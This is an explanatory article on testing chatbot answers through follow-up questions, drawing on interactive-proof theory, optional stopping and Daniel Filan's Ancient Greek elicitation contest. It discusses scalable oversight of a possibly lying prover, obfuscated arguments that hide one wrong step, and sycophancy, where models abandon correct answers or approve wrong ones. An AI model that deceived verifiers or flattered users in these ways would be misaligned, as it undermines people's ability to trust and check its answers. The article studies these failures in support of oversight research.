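# Testing whether chatbots can answer expert questions by asking follow-up questions

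## How a follow-up test works and what it is meant to show

A follow-up test checks how well a chatbot handles an expert question. A questioner, who may be a person or another AI model, asks the chatbot the question, reads the answer, and asks about anything that seems unclear or doubtful. They continue until a stopping rule ends the conversation, and the questioner then accepts or rejects the answer.

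A follow-up test is meant to check whether a chatbot's answer is right by asking the chatbot further questions about it. Most published scores for chatbots come instead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The model replies once to each question, and a grader marks the reply. A follow-up test is closer to ordinary use, where a person who doubts an answer can ask about it. It also differs from the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human and the machine can pass with wrong answers if they are the sort a human would give. Someone who does not know the right answer can still run a follow-up test, which is its appeal and also the source of most of its difficulties.

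### The procedure

The questioner decides on the wording of the question, asks the model in a new conversation and saves the first answer. The questioner then notes every concern about that answer, such as an unfamiliar term, a step that seems to be missing or a figure that conflicts with a textbook, and asks a follow-up question about each one in the same conversation. The reply may resolve the concern, leave it unresolved or raise a new one. The questioner stops and accepts the answer when no concerns are left, or rejects it if a concern remains after every attempt to resolve it. The model may change its answer along the way, so a usable record includes both the first answer and the last.

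An informal version appears in Astral Codex Ten's *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, a blog post inviting readers to send in questions for Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading paid model. The blogger promised to show the first result rather than pick the best of several attempts, and to keep any further questions in the same chat, where readers could see them all. The first rule matters because the best reply from five phrasings of a question can overstate how well the model usually answers. The second lets readers see any help the follow-up questions gave the model.

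To illustrate the steps, suppose an engineer with no chemistry beyond school asks how many stereoisomers 2,3,4-trihydroxypentanedioic acid has. Stereoisomers are versions of a molecule with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. This molecule has a chain of five carbon atoms with identical ends, and each of the three middle carbons carries a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom with a hydrogen atom attached).

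The model answers that there are four. The engineer has found a rule of thumb online that gives eight stereoisomers (2 × 2 × 2) for a molecule with three carbon atoms of this sort, and asks why the answer is only four. The model replies that the rule overcounts when both ends of the chain are alike, because some of the eight arrangements are the same molecule upside down. The engineer asks for a way to see this on paper. The model suggests drawing the chain vertically, with each hydroxyl group to the left or the right, and then giving each of the eight drawings a half turn on the table. Left-left-left becomes right-right-right, left-left-right becomes left-right-right, and so on, which sorts the eight drawings into four pairs. The engineer does this, confirms in a textbook that a half turn leaves the molecule unchanged, has no concerns left and accepts the answer, which is correct.

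The same procedure can just as easily end with a wrong answer. If the model had answered eight, the engineer might have asked why, and the model would have explained that three carbon atoms with two arrangements each give eight combinations. That explanation is clear and agrees with the rule of thumb online. An engineer with no reason to think about the ends of the chain would have had no concerns left and accepted an answer that is off by a factor of two.

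### Three claims that a satisfied questioner may make

A questioner who is satisfied after a follow-up test may conclude that this answer is correct, that the model can answer such questions without help, or that someone who knows the field can guide the model to the answer. People move from one conclusion to another without noticing, but any of them can be true while another is false, and each requires different evidence.

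Checking whether an answer is correct means comparing it with the world, using an authoritative solution or a test, like the engineer's drawings, that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. The model's account of its own reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it may not describe how the model actually produced the answer. They propose setting aside the model's inner workings and testing whether the content of the explanation holds up when checked.

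The claim that a model can answer such questions unaided is about its first answers, before any follow-up, across many questions. One correct answer is weak evidence, since a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success across a family. If models are this inconsistent on easy questions, one good conversation about a hard question is little evidence of how the model would do in the next. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the first answers in many fresh conversations, not from anything after a follow-up.

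It is easiest to establish that an expert can lead the model to the answer, but this result is also easily mistaken for a stronger one. Suppose the model says eight, a chemist asks whether the two ends of the chain are alike, and the model corrects itself to four. The final answer is right, and the model evidently had some grasp of the chemistry, but the chemist supplied the key idea. Daniel Filan saw this with an Ancient Greek exercise that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong by default and right after some prodding. In *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, he writes that he could extract the answer only because he "knew what to ask about". When he invited people who knew no Greek to get the answer from the same model, none of the roughly twenty entries succeeded with that model. *Experience report what number is this* (2025), from the software-testing blog DevelopSense, raises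 the general question of how much of a chatbot's success after nudging "is really our own contribution". One way to find out is to have a second questioner, who does not know the answer, start from the same first reply.

### Who is asking

A questioner who knows the answer can judge whether the model's answer is correct without asking follow-ups. For every other purpose of the follow-ups, that knowledge is a problem, because the questioning gives it away. The questioner presses when the model is wrong and stops when it is right, so continued questioning signals a wrong answer even when the questioner says nothing about chemistry.

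The engineer is a different kind of questioner, who does not know the answer but can check some of the steps. The reliability of such a person's verdict depends largely on which steps they happen to check. If the engineer had checked only that 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the arithmetic would have been correct but the conclusion would still have been wrong.

A questioner who can do neither can judge an answer only by its surface features. They can catch some errors by noticing when an answer contradicts itself or dodges the question. But they are satisfied by answers that are clear, confident and consistent with whatever they have read, and a wrong answer can be all of these.

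A qualified professional can be either kind of questioner. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields, had them write questions from their own work, and then asked them to judge AI systems' answers. The experts marked just over half of the individual claims as definitely correct. Those systems are long out of date, so the figure doesn't show how accurate current models are. The experts' hesitation is still relevant, though, because Malaviya and colleagues attributed it partly to the difficulty of judging facts confidently in a short time. A cardiologist reading an answer about a rare drug interaction may be in the same position as the engineer, or a worse one.

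### Four kinds of follow-up

What a reply is worth depends on what the questioner asked for. The examples below all concern the acid.

| Kind | What the questioner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying follow-up | Asks for an explanation or more detail, with no objection and no new information | "What is a stereoisomer?" |
| Challenge | Disputes the answer or asks the model to reconsider it | "That looks wrong to me. Are you sure?" |
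| Hint | Gives the model information about where the right answer lies, on purpose or by accident | "Have you allowed for the two ends being the same?" |
| Check | Asks for something that can be tested against more than the model's word | "Show me how to count them on paper." |

Most people first ask clarifying follow-ups, which help them understand the answer. Zhang and colleagues do not count these as evidence, though they allow that a clarification may help the questioner choose a better check later. They consider it more productive to question a premise, ask for support for an inference, propose a counterexample or request a test that can be run. The value of a check depends on the likelihood of a false pass, their term for a wrong answer getting through.

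A challenge signals displeasure without adding facts about the subject, so a model prone to sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) may abandon a correct answer. Holding firm is also hard to interpret, because the model may stick to a wrong answer too.

Hints are hard to rule out because a prompt can reveal information about the answer without stating it. Under the rules of Filan's contest in *My unsupervised elicitation challenge*, telling the model the correct answer was plainly cheating, and giving it wrong answers or telling it how often people succeed was cheating to some degree. Giving it every Ancient Greek textbook was allowed. His rules separate general knowledge of the field from information about the particular answer. A success rate is information about the answer because a model told that nearly everyone fails can infer that the obvious answer is wrong.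 "Are you sure?" is also a hint if the questioner asks it only after wrong answers. A questioner who does not know the answer cannot leak it this way, but can still steer the model towards their own mistaken belief.

### Expert-level questions and answer keys

An expert-level question is one that a specialist can answer but an educated outsider cannot, even after some searching. The acid question is easier, since a patient outsider could find the answer in a textbook. Astral Codex Ten asked readers for questions of similar difficulty, too hard to look up immediately but within existing human knowledge, and suggested that answering one should take about an hour of searching and combining sources. Malaviya and colleagues asked their experts for technical questions that a single web page might not fully answer.

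Scoring a test also requires an answer key, which is the answer fixed in advance as correct. A grader compares the model's answer with the key. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions but takes judgement for open answers, and testers often give the job to another language model, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes for several of the company's evaluations. Many questions that professionals ask in practice have no key. Only 444 of the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA were of the type with a single unambiguous answer; the others included requests for advice, opinions and responses to hypothetical scenarios. Results from questions with a key may not apply to questions without one.

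Researchers who automate the questioner have used two question sets with answer keys. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set, while non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access.

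*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from dozens of subjects. The team required each question to have an unambiguous, easily verified solution that a quick internet search would not turn up, and they threw out any question that the leading models of the time could answer.

Both sets have aged quickly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that version in mid-November, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Saturation is a problem for follow-up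 tests because a questioner is judged on catching wrong answers, and a top model now gives few of them on GPQA Diamond.

### How much satisfaction is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a questioner's satisfaction should change anyone's confidence that an answer is right. It is the probability of an outcome when the answer is right, divided by the probability of the same outcome when the answer is wrong. Doctors use the same ratio to decide how much a positive test result should raise their suspicion of a disease.

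Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering some kind of question correctly, and its right answers satisfy a questioner 90% of the time and its wrong answers 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 700 right, and 630 of those answers satisfy the questioner. It gets 300 wrong, and 210 of those answers also satisfy the questioner. Of the 840 satisfying answers, 630 are right, so when the conversation satisfies the questioner, the chance that the answer is right rises from 70% to 75%.

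The likelihood ratio here is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3. In general, the odds that the answer is right after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 7 to 3, multiplied by 9/7, become 3 to 1, which is 75% again. If right and wrong answers satisfied the questioner equally often, the ratio would be 1, and even a conversation that felt long and searching would provide no evidence about whether the answer was right.

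Dissatisfaction is more informative in this example. The questioner is dissatisfied with 70 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so an unsatisfying answer has a 44% chance of being right, down from 70%.

To raise the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 95%, the questioner would need a likelihood ratio of about 8. If right answers still satisfied the questioner 90% of the time, wrong ones could do so only about 11% of the time. If every right answer satisfied the questioner but wrong ones still did so 70% of the time, the chance would rise only to 77%. Nearly all the improvement therefore has to come from rejecting more wrong answers. A single conversation can't show how often wrong answers get through. Estimating that rate takes a batch of questions with an answer key, including a fair number that the model gets wrong.

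## When a passed question counts as evidence: the theory

For some questions, a check can be designed to limit how often a wrong answer passes, and the questioner can calculate that limit without a batch of test questions. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the 1980s in the theory of interactive proofs. The theory gives the number of passed checks needed to accept an answer, but only under conditions that few conversations with a chatbot meet.

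### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover, who wants to establish a claim and may be lying, and a verifier, who decides whether to accept it. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, where they compared it to a proof "explained in class". A lecturer can wait for listeners to ask about the crucial points, whereas someone writing a proof has to answer every possible question in advance.

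The definition in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), has two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can almost always get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or know how it works. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses.

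*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard example. A prover claims that two network diagrams, each a set of dots joined by lines, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which diagram it was. If the two differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time, and passes 20 rounds in a row less than once in a million attempts.

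The verifier in this example can't answer the main question but knows the answer to every small one, because the coin toss decided it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain itself usually has no independent way to check whether the reply is right.

Shu and colleagues turned protocols of this kind into a benchmark for AI models, with 100 cases from 15 problems. A false claim would pass any of its protocols at most about once in eight million attempts. Every claim in the benchmark is true, so each failure means the model failed to prove a true claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model since superseded, averaged 62 out of 100 over three runs. In eight of the 40 cases that take several rounds, it found the right method but still failed. So even where a pass is nearly conclusive, a failure may only mean that the model handled the procedure badly.

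### A fallible person as the verifier

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person, who may misread a table or get tired. Their prover is a chatbot, which may reply badly even when its claim is true. In their running example, a chatbot gives a conference organiser a schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts.

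The claim must be definitely true or false. The claim, the schedule, and the records of when speakers and rooms are available all stay fixed throughout the review. If the model revises the schedule, the review starts over. Before the conversation, the organiser turns the claim into a complete list of requirements: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. Because the list already exists, the model's replies can't change what the organiser checks.

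The organiser also has a round budget T, the largest number of questions they can ask before getting tired. In each round they draw one requirement at random and ask the model for the relevant entries and times. Suppose they draw a requirement about a speaker called Lee, whose keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and whose panel runs from 10:15 to 10:45. This check fails whatever the model replies, because the organiser compares the reply with the original records, in which the two times overlap.

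Two numbers determine how much a pass is worth. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly. If the list has J requirements and at least one is broken, a random draw finds a broken one with a chance of at least 1/J, so q = 1 − 1/J. The other number, c, is the lowest chance that the organiser does carry out the check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail if the check exposes it and the organiser makes no mistake, and the chance of both is at least c(1 − q). Zhang and colleagues cautiously treat every other case as a pass, so the chance that a false claim passes a round is at most

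1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the combined bound above, so the value rises more when false claims are less likely to pass the check. The organiser accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that the organiser will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. The review ends in rejection if the claim fails a single check or the rounds run out, although running out of rounds does not show that the claim is false.

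A clarifying follow-up doesn't change the evidence value, because a model can explain what the sessions are about equally well whether or not two of them clash. The follow-up still uses one of the T rounds.

### The two guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove one theorem about false claims and one about true claims. The first is a soundness result. If the claim is false, then whatever strategy the model follows,

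Pr(the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

The proof is easiest to follow as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each check passing. A pass divides the money by the combined bound, and a failure takes all of it. With a combined bound of 0.8, a pass turns one dollar into $1.25. If the claim is false, a pass happens at most 80% of the time, so the gambler has on average no more than 0.8 × $1.25 = $1 after the round. The same holds in every later round, so no series of these bets can average more than one dollar. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would average more than one dollar.

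Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of statistical methods built on the same betting argument. The argument holds even if the rounds aren't independent, as long as the combined bound holds in each round whatever happened in earlier ones, including when the model adapts its replies to the questions so far.

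The second theorem is about completeness. Let a be the lowest chance that the model, when its claim is true, gives an adequate reply, meaning one that is truthful and contains what the organiser needs for the check. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and K is no larger than T, then

Pr(a true claim is accepted) ≥ (a × c) multiplied by itself K times, or (ac)^K.

When a and c vary from round to round, the bound is the product of their values over the K rounds. A true claim passes only if both the model and the organiser succeed in every round. Extra rounds therefore make it harder for false claims to pass but also give true claims more chances to fail.

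### A review with five requirements

Suppose a schedule has five requirements, one of which is broken. The organiser draws one at random each round, checks it correctly 98% of the time and tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. Then q is 0.8, and the combined bound is 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.804. The evidence value is about 3 after five passes, 8.9 after ten, 17 after thirteen and 21 after fourteen, so the organiser needs fourteen passes in a row to reach the 20 that a 5% tolerance requires. If they stopped after five passes because the list has five requirements, the false claim could get through about a third of the time.

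Now suppose the schedule is sound and the model also replies adequately 98% of the time. The chance that a round goes well is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and the chance that all fourteen go well is about 57%. The schedule's chance of passing is at least that high, and may be higher because some mistakes do no harm. But as far as the theory shows, the procedure could still reject more than four in ten sound schedules. To guarantee a 90% chance of passing, the model and the organiser would each have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

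True claims are accepted at least 57% of the time and false ones at most 5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 11, the same kind of ratio used earlier for a satisfied questioner. If 70% of such schedules were sound, acceptance would raise the chance that this one is sound from 70% to about 96%. If only 10% were sound, acceptance would raise it from 10% to about 56%. The 5% limit therefore does not mean that an accepted answer is 95% certain to be right, and the chance can be much lower on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

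Random draws are useful mainly when nobody can check everything. With only five requirements, the organiser would do better to check each one once. A schedule with a broken requirement would then pass only if the organiser misjudged that requirement, which happens at most 2% of the time. A sound schedule would pass at least 82% of the time, because the organiser would make five checks instead of fourteen.

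### Questions that follow the conversation

People rarely choose follow-up questions at random. They pursue whatever looked odd in the last reply, which is sensible but removes the guarantee that random choice provides. In the five-requirement case, a random question had a one-in-five chance of testing the broken requirement, whatever the model wrote. An organiser who asks about whatever seems suspicious may never ask about Lee, because the model described Lee's sessions clearly and was vague about the rooms, even without any intention to mislead. Since the chance of asking about the broken requirement could be zero, the only safe value for q is 1, and passed checks then provide no evidence.

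Zhang and colleagues restore the guarantee by mixing in random checks. Before each round, the organiser sets the probability that the question will test a randomly drawn requirement. Otherwise, the organiser asks whatever the conversation suggests. The model receives only the question, with no indication of how it was chosen. If the organiser draws at random half the time in the five-requirement case, the chance of catching a false claim in one round is at least half of what it was, so the guarantee requires 30 passes instead of 14. Questions that follow the conversation may well expose an error sooner, but the theory doesn't count that benefit.

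A model can also adjust a later reply to suit an earlier question. If asked about the keynote and then the panel, it could give a panel time that avoids a clash. Fixed records prevent this in the schedule review. For cases without such records, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving the model's state once it has committed to an answer and returning to that state before each new question, so that no reply can depend on the other questions. The proof covers only formal computations, and it fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the questioner doesn't reset. A chatbot user can do something similar by asking each question in a separate branch of the conversation, starting from the same first answer. Contradictions between the branches are a reason to doubt that answer.

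### Why "ask until satisfied" is a faulty rule

If a questioner keeps asking until a reply satisfies them, their satisfaction is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if they had asked only once. Suppose that in any one round a right answer has a 60% chance of satisfying them and a wrong answer has a 20% chance. If they ask once, satisfaction has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they may ask up to ten times, stopping at the first satisfying reply, and the rounds are independent, a right answer almost always satisfies them and a wrong one does 89% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.1.

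Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. Standard significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance and, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out, lose their guarantees when researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop. Ramdas and colleagues trace warnings about optional stopping to the 1940s. They also cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

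Stopping early is not a problem in itself. In the schedule review, the organiser may check the evidence value after every round and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because the first theorem limits the chance that a false claim ever reaches that value. This works because the organiser fixed the threshold beforehand and one failed check ends the review. A questioner who asks until satisfied has no fixed threshold and responds to a failed check by asking another question. Someone who weighed every reply properly, including the bad ones, could also stop at any time, but it is a mistake to judge the answer by the last reply and ignore earlier ones that raised concerns.

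Letting a model revise its answer and try again raises the chance that a wrong answer gets through. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one review of one claim, and they state that it doesn't control the error over repeated cycles of revision and review. If a model offers ten wrong answers in turn, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting through its review, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. To keep the overall chance to 5% across up to ten versions, a questioner could allow only 0.5% for each, which in the five-requirement case means 25 passes per version instead of 14.

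### Why replies from one model are not independent witnesses

Several replies that agree can seem like several witnesses giving the same account. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even fairly unreliable witnesses can establish a fact if they independently agree, because false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two conditions for this. First, each report must carry some weight on its own, because independent agreement between reports that carry none adds no support. Second, given whether the claim is true, one report must not make another more or less likely.

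Suppose two witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the claim starts at even odds. If they are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds by 9, and the claim becomes 90% likely. If the second only repeats the first, the odds are 3 to 1 and the claim is 75% likely, and further repetition doesn't change this. Replies in one conversation are close to the second case because they come from the same trained model, which receives its earlier replies as input.

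Fresh conversations remove only the second of these problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the remaining one. They asked 15 small and medium-sized open models to estimate quantities in 529 questions, many times each, without letting any reply influence another. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. By the usual formula, N correlated answers count as N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) independent ones, so thirty answers from the same model count as 1.1.

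Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, averaging would have removed at least 74%. The answers to any one question varied independently, but around the wrong value. Asking again therefore shows what the model tends to answer, which may be far from the truth. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. These figures may differ for larger models and other kinds of question.

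Agreement is also a poor guide to correctness on expert-level questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports that a model's samples strongly agreed in 77% of results on GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions described earlier, and 48% of those results were wrong. The problem may persist as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeats every time stay as common or become more so. These repeated errors often differ between models, which is a reason to ask a second model.

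The schedule review doesn't need the replies to be independent, because it compares each one with records that the model did not write. One check against the timetable would show that the replies about Lee are wrong, even if a hundred of them agreed.

### Where false-pass bounds come from

A useful bound on how often wrong answers pass requires a check that catches them at a known rate. One option is to check requirements drawn at random from a complete list, but this is weak when the list is long and breaking just one requirement makes the claim false. Other options are an exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, and a randomised test that spreads any error widely enough to be noticed.

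Zhang and colleagues' example of a randomised test is Freivalds' check, which tests whether one large matrix (a grid of numbers) is the product of two others. The verifier picks a random string of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn and, separately, by the claimed product, then compares the results. If the claimed product has even one wrong entry, the results differ at least half the time. The table shows how much this rate matters when the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim is 5%.

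| Check used in each round | Chance of exposing a false claim, if done correctly | Chance the person does it correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5 requirements, at random | At least 1 in 5 | 98% | 14 | 57% |
| One of 100 requirements, at random | At least 1 in 100 | 90% | 332 | Almost 0 |
| One of 100 requirements, at random in a fifth of rounds | At least 1 in 500 | 90% | 1,663 | Almost 0 |
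| Freivalds' check | At least 1 in 2 | About 99% | 5 | 91% |

Zhang and colleagues also compare five of these small checks with multiplying the tables directly, which is exact but more demanding. They assume that a person would multiply correctly about 94% of the time, so a wrong product could get through about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for the five checks. This advantage depends on the mental load they assume for direct multiplication. When they halve that load, direct multiplication also meets the 5% target.

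Random sampling also works well when a wrong answer must contain many errors. If every false claim had to break at least a tenth of the requirements, 29 correctly performed random checks would bring the chance of accepting one below 5%, whether the list had a hundred requirements or a million. Guan and colleagues' method relies on this. They tested it on computations that query an image classifier up to 67 million times, and the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries.

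Expert answers are often long arguments that a single bad step can ruin. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an extreme version, called an obfuscated argument. A model breaks a problem into many parts and answers all but one correctly, but nobody can feasibly find the wrong one, even knowing that it exists. Questions about individual steps will rarely hit the error, and the questioner may not recognise it when one does.

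### What is left without a known bound

Most expert questions have no known bound on how often a wrong answer would pass. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together for a patient with kidney disease. The doctor has no complete list of requirements to draw from and no program that can mark the reply, and the answer could be wrong because of something neither the doctor nor the model mentions. If the model cites a source, the doctor can check that it exists and supports the answer, but the source itself may be mistaken.

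Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems take the bounds as given and don't show how to get them from free conversation. The chance that the person checks correctly is also difficult to establish, because it has to hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the model's replies are accurate but confusingly laid out. An average success rate across many people isn't enough. They tested no people, and their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, without prescribed checks or an acceptance threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model acting as verifier may reject sound replies or miss errors when a question is near the limit of its own knowledge.

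In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) avoid the problem of human error by using an algorithm as the verifier and having it consult human judgement only occasionally. Their method treats those judgements as correct by definition, so it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether a judgement is right.

A failed check is informative even without a bound on false passes. That bound limits how often wrong answers pass, so it matters for accepting an answer. The case for rejecting one depends on how often right answers fail, and they rarely do if the model usually replies adequately and the questioner checks carefully. If a doctor repeats a chatbot's dose calculation and gets a different result, the doctor has good reason to reject the answer without knowing how many other errors the check would have missed.

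Before sending a follow-up, a questioner can also consider whether the reply would be different if the model's answer were wrong. If not, they can choose another question. Writing down the checks before reading the model's explanation makes the explanation less likely to influence which checks they choose.

Working backwards from the number of passes also helps. For five passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a wrong answer below 5%, each must have at least a 45% chance of catching a wrong answer that the earlier ones missed. A doctor may not know the real figure but can often tell whether 45% is plausible. It might be plausible for checks that use different sources and test different parts of the answer, but not for five questions about the same step, because if the first misses the error, the others probably will too.

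## Reports from people who questioned a chatbot themselves

A few people have published accounts of questioning a chatbot about a difficult subject in enough detail to show what the questions achieved. The most detailed is Daniel Filan's account of the Ancient Greek contest he launched in April 2026, which was mentioned earlier.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

Filan was learning Ancient Greek from a textbook and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark his answers. He began to worry that the model was too ready to approve them, so he asked it to do the exercises itself. One exercise at the end of the third chapter gives a list of words and some sentences with gaps, such as "And Π is a ___ letter, not a Latin one". The model chose sensible words but got some of the accents wrong. Filan, who had been studying for a week, could see the mistakes.

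In ancient Greek, an acute accent (ό) on the last vowel of a word becomes a grave accent (ὸ) when another word follows. The word for "Greek" is Ἑλληνικόν on its own, but it must be written Ἑλληνικὸν before γράμμα ("letter"). Claude often wrote Ἑλληνικόν γράμμα. Only the slant of the accent is wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the rule has no reason to check it.

Under a related rule, a word before εἰσιν ("are") usually gains an acute accent on its last vowel, unless the second-to-last vowel already has one. For example, σύμφωνα ("consonants") becomes σύμφωνά εἰσιν ("are consonants"). The model often left out this extra accent.

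When Filan hinted at what was wrong, the model corrected it, though he had to prod it several times and know when to stop. Since he knew the answer, this success doesn't show how much of the Greek came from the model. Filan gives better evidence in *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*. He translated the passage into English and asked Claude to translate it back, and every accent came out right, although an English text contains no hint about Greek accents. (The model still made a different mistake, which Filan compares to confusing "a" and "an".)

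The contest asked people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer from the same model. Entrants sent in a prompt or a completed exercise, and Filan told them whether it was right. He wanted to imitate a situation where an AI can do a task but the person who needs it done can't check the result. The exercise suited this because the answers weren't online and most AI researchers have never studied Greek. When nobody had succeeded after eleven days, he offered a prize of $100 and a textbook, and many more people tried.

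### What the entrants tried

Filan received just over 20 submissions, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 were correct. Most entrants either asked Claude to check its work for mistakes, or generated many attempts and asked Claude to pick the best. Filan had the impression that these strategies did worse on average than just pasting in the exercise with extended thinking on, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers.

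Double-checking failed because Opus 4.6 was, in Filan's words, "near-blind" to accents as something to check. Picking the best attempt failed because the model never produced the right form of some words.

Extra effort didn't help either. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 on a system of Claude agents told to be thorough and review the result. One run at a high compute setting and another at a lower one both gave wrong answers. Another entrant urged Claude to write Python scripts and verify its work step by step, then gave a fresh copy of the model the exercise without those instructions. The fresh copy filled one gap differently, but when the entrant asked about this, it agreed that the first version was better.

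One entrant produced an answer with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then asked Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini account to check it rigorously. All of them said it was correct. Its only error was in a line that has σύμφωνα εἰσιν without the extra accent. The line before has the singular of the same word with the accent (σύμφωνόν ἐστιν). Someone who knew no Greek could have noticed the difference and asked about it. Some differences of this kind are legitimate, so the question would not have settled whether the answer was correct, but it would have drawn attention to the error.

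A reader eventually got a correct answer from Opus 4.6, but only after learning the answer. The reader's prompt stressed how much text the model could use, so that it would not stop early, and described the grader as "maximally strict". Filan saw no obvious cheating and gave partial credit. Someone who didn't know the answer could have written the same prompt, but couldn't have told that this run was correct and earlier ones were not. Another entrant, who learned the answer after two hours of trying, spent 15 more minutes and still couldn't devise a procedure that would work on similar exercises.

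Filan thinks two untried approaches would probably have worked. One was to have Claude complete the passage, translate it into English and back, and copy the accents from the result. He admits this would have been hard to think of in advance, and it has little use outside language exercises.

The other was to have Claude teach the entrant elementary Greek, which the rules allowed. Filan suggests asking what the first five chapters of a standard textbook cover. An entrant who asked only for what the exercise required might have received a lesson that left out accents, for the same reason that the double-checks did. An entrant who knew the accent rules could have checked each word without asking the model. Filan himself took about a week to learn enough, longer than most entrants would have wanted to spend.

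### A newer model and a missed setting

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a little over a week after the contest began. Filan tried it on the exercise, got a wrong answer and concluded that the challenge still stood. He had not realised that adaptive thinking, which lets the model reason before answering when a task seems hard, was off. With it on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise at the first attempt, without follow-up questions. Entrants discovered this before he did, and some posted correct answers publicly. He then retired the challenge. He also saw a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved the exercise in one go from a slightly reformatted word list.

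In Filan's trials, Opus 4.7 failed or succeeded at the exercise depending on one setting, which many informal reports don't mention. If he had published only his first trial, it would have looked like evidence that the model could not do the exercise.

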